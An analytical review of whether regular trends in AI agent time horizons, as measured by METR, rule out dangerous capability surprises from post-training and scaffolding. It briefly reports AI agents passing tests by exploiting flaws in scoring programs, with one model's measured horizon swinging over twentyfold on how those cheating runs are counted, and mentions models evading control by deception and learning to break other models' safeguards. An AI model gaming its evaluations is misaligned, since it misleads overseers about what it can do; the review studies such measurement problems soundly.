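# Whether smooth trends in AI agent performance answer the worry about capability surprise after training

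## The argument from capability surprise and the reply from trends

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. One argument for regulating them rests on capability surprise: a model may turn out to be able to do something important that its developers, testers or regulators had not expected at that time. If the capability is dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, people may discover it too late to act. Skeptics reply that AI models' abilities have grown along regular, measurable trends, so a government that watches the trends has little reason to fear a surprise. The dispute has changed since about 2024 because much of the recent gain in ability has come from work that developers do after a model's main training run.

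That main run is called pre-training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do to the model's weights afterwards, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Before post-training, a model given the line "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" may well continue with more questions of the same sort, as a page from a household forum would.

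Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, to get better answers by working through a problem at length first. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model (tools, memory, prompts, loops, helper agents) that lets it act as an agent. For example, a model that could otherwise only write advice about booking a dentist's appointment can book one if it has a calendar and a browser. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance out of it by prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or using more computing at run time. The simplest form is telling the model to show its working. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test finds a model can do and the more that somebody later gets it to do.

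### The argument of 2023

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the argument from surprise a form that later writers have adopted. They were concerned with models that have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make new chemical or biological weapons, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception. They did not think any model at the time had such abilities, but they argued that nobody could reliably predict which future model would.

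A language model's overall error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computing power, parameters and data, but some particular abilities improve quite suddenly. Testing helps only in part, because a general model might perform far more tasks than anyone could check. Users also find new abilities after release by fine-tuning the model on their own data, connecting it to a search engine or a calculator, or simply telling it to reason step by step. A developer may therefore release a model in good faith without knowing about its dangerous abilities, and by the time users discover them, others may have copied or stolen the model. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules should apply throughout a model's life, with risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outsiders, and fresh assessments when someone discovers a new way to enhance it.

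CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a briefing for policymakers from a European think tank, argues that if a model lies in one of a hundred tests, the testers know it can lie, but if it lies in none, they have learned only about those hundred situations. This seems right, but it is also true of tests of drugs and bridges, and it does not show that hidden abilities are common or dangerous. Among their examples of late discovery, CFG and Anderljung and colleagues both include the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made OpenAI's models answer with nonsense. That was an unforeseen malfunction rather than a dangerous skill.

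### From emergence to post-training

The evidence for sudden improvement came mostly from research on "emergent" abilities. Anderljung and colleagues relied on cases that Jason Wei and others had collected in 2022, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a similar case to policymakers, using a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Models did no better than chance on the test before improving sharply, and nobody had a way to predict when the improvement would come.

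Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by the scoring method. Suppose, for example, that a model must give a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right, and that errors in the digits are independent. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. The score barely changes at first and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

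Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since what counts about a self-driving car is whether it crashes. They added that even if some smooth measure lies behind each jump, forecasters often do not know beforehand which one it will be. Later work has weakened the second point. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be fitted using only small models. The same method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. It also predicted how much larger models would gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step, and from self-consistency, in which a model answers several times and its most common answer is used. This is good evidence that gains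 from elicitation can be regular. But GPT-4 was a year old by then and both techniques were already in use, so the researchers knew what to look for, and the result does not show that gains from techniques not yet invented can be predicted.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, when many observers had expected a much larger pre-trained one. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, its best guess for the base model. Performance rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The improvement probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero allows a clearer comparison because its base model is public. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

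Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, applied this argument to law. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The small version of o1 almost certainly fell below that line, but it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They wrote that the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly also come from the scaffold and the computing power used to run them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the same criticism of rules in several jurisdictions, and *Beyond Training* (2026) extends it to abilities that users add at run time.

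This argument mixes two complaints. The first is that regulators rely on the wrong measure, training compute, when ability now comes from other sources too. The second is that nobody can foresee the gains, and only this one concerns surprise. A government could address the first by measuring what finished agents can do, which is what the skeptics' trends measure.

### Three things that can surprise

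"Surprise" itself needs taking apart, because a forecast may succeed against one kind and be useless against another.

A known ability can improve faster than people expect. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute found it a step up in cyberattack skills, where performance was already rising fast. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that on a broader index of capabilities the model was not far off trend. All three descriptions can be true. A trend is the right tool for judging how unexpected such a model was, because the question is how far its performance was from the trend line.

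Developers can also be surprised by which ability appears, because there is no trend for an ability that testers are not measuring. Nobody had plotted one for Farsi, for example. A trend on software tasks is at best indirect evidence about persuasion or about skill at breaking other models' safeguards. Models have picked up that last skill without explicit training, according to *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

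The same post is mainly about another kind of surprise, over when an ability becomes dangerous. Its example comes from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) a year for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later he would lose 90%. These figures must be rough, since by the usual Elo formula that change takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at the stated pace. Still, steady progress in strength produces a fairly abrupt change in who wins.

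Yet the example supports the skeptics more than the post acknowledges. Anyone who knew the grandmaster's rating, the computer's rating and the computer's yearly gain could have estimated roughly when the computer would overtake the grandmaster. The change was abrupt but predictable because both players were rated on the same scale. For AI, the equivalent of the grandmaster's rating is the hazardous level, the level of an ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, as a safety policy or a law defines it. Even if the trend is smooth, it may not be possible to place that level on the same scale. A trend may therefore remove the surprise about rate without removing the other two.

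### The reply as an argument

The skeptics' reply is more often gestured at than spelled out. In full it would need four premises:

1. The performance of AI agents, which includes the gains from post-training, has followed a regular trend.
2. What others can add to a model after its developers have tested it is small, or at least bounded.
3. The trend predicts later models, even when the methods of building them change.
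4. The trend can be translated into a forecast of when models will reach a hazardous level.

Conclusion: surprise from post-training is a weak ground for regulation.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed here asserts all of it, and some who supply a premise would reject the conclusion.

Premise 1, that the trend is regular, has the clearest support. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* states it with figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every four months since 2024. Marcus says something close to this premise when he places Mythos near the trend, though he objects that a 50% success rate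 is a low bar.

It is hard to find anyone who defends premise 2, that outsiders can add only a little. *Observational Scaling Laws* shows that some gains from elicitation are predictable, but not that they are small. The argument needs this premise because a trend line records how models performed in the setups their testers used. If an outsider with a better scaffold can greatly improve a released model's performance, an ability could arrive earlier than the trend line indicates. Epoch AI's example suggests that such large gains are possible without additional training. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, makes the model inside it a far more capable programmer through tools and design alone.

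*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also relies on premise 3, the claim that the trend will go on predicting. It extrapolates from the recent rate to agents that can do a month of software work by the end of 2027, while calling the exercise irresponsible. Marcus rejects the premise, pointing out that a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doubling until it leaves for college. His objection is that progress may fall short of the trend, which would disappoint investors but would not by itself alarm a regulator. The worry about surprise is that progress may exceed the trend, and someone who doubts the trend will hold cannot rule that out.

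Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, comes closest to premise 4, that the trend shows when danger arrives. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, he expects plenty of warning because he thinks progress will be continuous by default and good measurement can help to make it so. He also says that without some continuous measure tied to the real world, the case for costly precautions has the same structure as a case for preparing against aliens who might land tomorrow. This second argument is about what can justify policy, so it could be reasonable even if progress were jumpy. Narayanan expects warning signs but does not claim that anyone can use the trend to predict the date when danger will arrive. Even his weaker claim is open to doubt, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether lesser "precursor"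 abilities always precede and predict dangerous ones.

Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, had opposed SB 1047 as premature in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. But he found a leap from harmless to catastrophic models the most plausible of the premises behind the fear of waiting. He relied instead on developers keeping control of such models and on governments reacting fast. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued in Fortune (2025) that no single model had taken off and that the leading ones cluster at similar scores. His evidence is about the gap between competitors, who could all surprise the public at the same time.

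Believers in gradual progress generally don't treat it as a reason to relax. The philosopher William MacAskill, in an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the view that things will be fine so long as the trendlines hold. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark (2026) describes feeling vertigo at the steady rise of an index of more than 40 benchmarks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and has an interest in the importance of its products, but the argument does not depend on him. A dangerous ability is still dangerous if it arrives when predicted, and being able to predict it may be a reason to legislate early. The four premises would therefore remove at most one ground for regulation.

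The trends also don't show which abilities will appear. Narayanan's answer is more measurement. He says that if no warning comes, the most likely reason is that people were not doing enough of the right kinds. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pressed him on a case in which the first proper trial finds that AI can already talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching. If they had not, he could see a case for some version of a pause, provided the evidence was compelling and the pause would really keep the ability from attackers.

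## How the time horizon is measured and how regular its growth is

Premise 1 of the skeptics' reply, that AI agents' performance has followed a regular trend, depends mostly on METR's time horizons. METR infers each time horizon from a thousand or more passes and failures, using human timings and a statistical model, and the choices it makes in doing so affect how fast progress appears to be.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

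METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and Thomas Kwa and colleagues gave the details in an accompanying paper. The method rests on the idea that agents fail mostly because they struggle to string many actions together, and less often because they lack the skill for any one step. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a good guide to whether an agent can do it. METR found that human time did predict success. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on the shortest tasks, and less often on tasks that take people longer.

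The version of the test METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short, and most of the others are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Five come from RE-Bench, a set of small research projects in machine learning. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. All are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. A typical task of several hours might be debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

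METR then works out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for its latest results, it pays skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. If nobody tried the task or nobody finished it, a researcher usually estimates the length. The people METR hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a freelancer or a new employee. Somebody who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

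To test an AI agent, METR tries a new model on a small practice set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it, and then runs it on every task in the main set, typically six to eight times each. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Software and human reviewers check for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR rescores those runs if necessary.

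To turn the passes and failures into a time horizon, METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both *h* and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that variants of one problem do not dominate the result.

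Solving the formula for task length gives the horizon at any other success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, so it completes twelve-hour tasks half the time. Since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is about 71 minutes. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. With β at 0.6, the curve also gives the model a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task, but the 228 tasks cannot be used to check this because none is longer than 30 hours.

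The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. The slope gives the doubling time. METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to the data up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often read it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's success rate can also vary among tasks that take people about the same time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them,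 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore a good guide to how an agent does across many tasks, but a poor guide to whether it can do a particular task near its horizon.

### A second set of tasks

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR repeated the measurement with a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then remeasured 14 of the original 33 models, which was a useful test of the trend because the models themselves had not changed.

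Some of their horizons changed a great deal. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose 11%. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of the March 2023 version fell 35%. METR also switched to different testing software, but it attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs.

The doubling times came out as follows, with the growth per year that the newer figures imply.

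| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year (newer figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The long-run figure hardly changed, which supports the trend, but less strongly than the near-identical numbers make it seem. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it used their old horizons in both trend lines. Most of the tasks also carried over from the old collection. The new points fit a straight line slightly less closely than the old ones did.

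When METR revised its tasks, the estimated time horizons of the GPT-4 models fell and those of the newest models rose, which made the line between them steeper. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it says happens when an organisation revises its tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the measured rate of recent growth depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

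*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post based on the same data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 89 days would mean seventeenfold growth a year. Both the post and METR's table indicate that progress has sped up, but their growth rates differ widely.

### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimates its 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. This jump did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66.

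In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, a METR researcher considered the choice of tasks the largest source of noise in the time horizon estimates. Only about 230 tasks covered lengths from a second to more than 20 hours, so the estimates depended heavily on which tasks happened to fall at a given length. About 15% of the tasks were public, and when METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most other models, leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%.

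Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The difference came almost entirely from four of the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. These are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. Its successes may therefore be genuine, but a handful of tasks still accounts for nearly five hours of its time horizon.

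The shape of the curve is another source of error. A logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, but strong models occasionally do fail them. Each such failure has a large effect on the fit. One failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% carries the same penalty as ten failures with a predicted chance of 50%. The fitting procedure reduces these penalties by making the curve shallower, and for a model near the top of the range, a shallower curve tends to cross the 50% line at a longer task.

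The METR researcher changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The researcher also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit was a simple one that gives every model's curve the same steepness.

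A mistake in METR's calculations had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from following noise, but METR had no good reason to prefer shallow curves. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so growth looked somewhat faster than it was. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR published the 131-day and 89-day doubling times in January, before the correction, so both are probably a little too short.

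The recorded lengths of the tasks are uncertain. According to the March analysis, about 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths will include many that METR has overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. In timed attempts, people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most of those lengths are estimates.

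To judge how much this matters, the researcher added extra random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks only. The method is very uncertain, and the true reduction could be anything from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

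Most of these corrections lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models but leave them inside METR's wide confidence intervals. Opus 4.6's true horizon could well be above 12 hours, but the known problems give more reason to think it is below.

### Criticism from outside METR

Witkin makes the harshest criticism in *Against the METR graph*, writing that the test shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He objects that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and that the tasks are contrived. Kwa and colleagues had already listed several ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

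In January 2026, METR published a general reply to critics by one of the paper's main authors. The author admits that the team did the minimum work needed for a solid result, because creating tasks and timing people on them was very expensive. But the author argues that the small sample does little to weaken the main finding, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000 and errors in the human timings are small by comparison.

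The reply is right that a bias affecting all tasks equally would not change the doubling time. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would simply be twice as long as it should be. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious, but its effect on the trend could still be small. If each tenfold increase in recorded length were really only an eightfold increase, then over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, the longest tasks would be overstated by a factor of about two and a half relative to the shortest. The long-run doubling time would rise only from 196 days to about 218.

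The same bias could matter much more over a short period. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has consistently misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. The author reports this concern but doesn't answer it.

Witkin's objection about contrived tasks is harder to dismiss. METR mostly accepts it and adds a further reason for caution. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score, so models tend to have practised that kind of task. This makes it very hard to build a test from these tasks that doesn't overstate how well models do at real work. METR also tends to write tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could introduce a selection bias.

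Figures from inside an AI company suggest that the overstatement is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate both what agents can do in real research and how fast they are improving. The figures support Naam's claim about what agents can do, although OpenAI's agents did improve quickly. A regular trend on METR's tasks does not by itself establish a regular trend on other work.

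Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same increase in heat anywhere on the thermometer. Growth that is exponential on one measure may therefore look quite different on another. This undermines claims that AI itself is "improving exponentially". It weakens premise 1 less, because a forecaster can use any quantity that grows regularly, even if its units are not equal steps of ability.

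*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides some evidence about how uneven METR's units are. It reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The line was close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for AI systems than the shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

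This bears on the apparent acceleration, because the best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore reflect minutes that were easy to gain. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which took place above 30 minutes. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days.

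### The ceiling of 2026

To estimate a model's time horizon reliably, METR needs tasks that the model can do and others that it cannot, because the 50% point lies between them. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point well, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged collection was nearly saturated in this sense. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The Mythos figure is a lower bound, so it cannot show whether the model was on the trend or far above it.

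In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures always gives a lower figure than counting them as successes, but with enough hard tasks the scoring choice should not make a difference this large (more than twentyfold). At the long-run rate of growth, the horizon would take about two and a half years to rise from the lowest figure to the highest.

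METR replaced its measurements in November 2026. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends "and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgment, and that models still do worse on the open-ended tasks than on coding. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

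That is about 110 days, slower than the 89 days in METR's January table but much faster than the long-run figure of 196. These are second-hand figures from a different set of tasks, so they do not simply extend the old trend line, but they suggest that growth continued past the point where METR's older tasks could measure it. METR still faces most of the same difficulties at the new lengths, because timing enough people on week-long tasks would cost far more than on hour-long ones.

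### The long-run slope and the recent rate

METR's author says that the slope of the long-run trend was always the most important number, and that no single model's horizon was ever precise. If GPT-2's horizon was three seconds, the horizon doubled between twelve and thirteen times in the nearly seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. If METR's figure for Opus 4.5 is twice what it should be, there was one fewer doubling, and the average doubling time is only about 9% longer. An error large enough to make one model's score almost meaningless therefore barely changes the long-run trend.

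Over nine months, the same error can substantially change the estimated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are about two and a half doublings apart, which gives a doubling time of 113 days. If Opus 4.5's time horizon were 170 minutes, the lower end of METR's confidence interval, the doubling time would be about 182 days, close to the long-run rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so METR can compare two models more precisely than it can measure either one, and its fitted rates use more than two models.

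There are also good reasons to believe that some of the acceleration is real. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is below 196 days, although it does not allow for a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks. The November results also support this. If the horizon had grown at the long-run rate from Opus 4.5 onwards, it would have reached 14 to 15 hours, just over a third of a working week, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

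Evidence from inside Anthropic is harder to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that evidence.

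The evidence therefore supports Premise 1 well for the average rate since 2019 on METR's kind of task, but much less well for the current rate, which someone planning a year ahead needs to know. At the average rate, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would reach about 36 hours a year later, just under a working week. At the rate METR measured for models since 2024, it would reach about 174 hours, slightly more than a working month.

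## How much scaffolding and other elicitation add to a fixed model

METR's chart shows how tested performance grows from one model to the next, but not how much further people can improve a particular model's performance after its test, which is the subject of premise 2. An agent that fails a task in June may complete it in December, with no change to the chart, because somebody has written better software around the same model.

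Suppose METR measures a time horizon of *h*, and the best available set-up would lengthen it to *g* × *h*. If *g* is the same for every model, the best achievable horizon has the same doubling time as the measured one, but it reaches any given length log₂ *g* doubling times earlier. For a *g* of 2, that is one doubling time, or between three and six and a half months at the rates in METR's January table. For a *g* of 4, it is twice as long. If *g* grows from model to model, the best achievable horizon rises faster than the measured trend. Skeptics could therefore accept a large elicitation gap if it were steady and somebody had measured it. A gap that varies unpredictably would weaken their argument more.

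### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a test of general knowledge, so they tried to put the improvements on one scale by converting each into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

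The compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of an improvement in terms of training compute. Researchers start with a model trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute *C*, and score it with and without the improvement. They then estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the new score. The gain is *C*′/*C*, so a gain of 5 means that the improvement did as much for that score as training with five times the compute.

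Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments, so they could usually set only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer did not improve noticeably on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

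Most of the improvements in the survey raised performance on some test by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, though a few made the model use a hundred times as much compute to run. With a scaffold called LATS, the model explores a tree of possible actions, runs its code and reflects on what went wrong. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so by that estimate LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to answer.

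Most of these numbers are less alarming for premise 2 than they look, because they compare an improved model with a bare one. A competent tester in 2026 would already give the model tools and let it reason at length, so the elicitation gap is only what somebody can add beyond that. The gains were also narrow, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in more recent models. They did not know how much several improvements would add in combination, or whether the gains would grow or shrink in larger models.

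### Gains on top of competent post-training

In a 2023 forum debate, a critic of capability tests argued that people often and unpredictably find new ways to elicit ability, so a tester is competing with everyone in the world who might find one. A defender of the tests replied that the gains from scaffolding generally did not seem that large, especially compared with the gains from bigger models. The defender added that testers could look directly for abilities that would make better scaffolds possible, such as noticing and correcting one's own errors. This reply is about as close as anyone has come to stating premise 2, although the defender was describing the techniques of the time and made no promise about later ones.

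An experiment by METR in March 2024 gave this reply some support. METR built agents from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and ran them on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as setting up a small web server, repairing a faulty one or answering a hard question with the help of a browser. It first kept a simple scaffold fixed and changed the version of GPT-4, from the raw pre-trained model to the June 2023 release. Then it kept that release fixed and improved the scaffold. The most elaborate scaffold had extra tools and proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

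OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's work on the agent then raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the model's developer has competently fine-tuned it for that kind of work, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

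The first of those gains matters to anyone who tests a model before its developer has finished with it. The second is closer to what an outsider could add after release, and METR's figure for it may be too low for three reasons. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, whereas someone who had stolen the weights could retrain the model freely. METR also left out many obvious techniques. Finally, it did not try scaffolds like LATS, which let an agent submit an answer, learn whether it was right and try again, because METR's tasks did not allow this. People who misuse a model may well get that kind of feedback. For instance, someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

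Other features of the experiment could have made the differences look too large. METR chose tasks of a difficulty that would separate these agents, and it spent only a day or two getting the raw model to act as an agent at all. Question answering and similar reasoning problems carried about 60% of the weight in the final score, so the result is weaker evidence about long pieces of work.

### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

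By 2026 the obvious candidates for a better scaffold were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial products that came out of years of work on making models useful to programmers. METR does most of its measurements with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. If the commercial products were much better than these scaffolds, METR's time-horizon estimates would be much too low.

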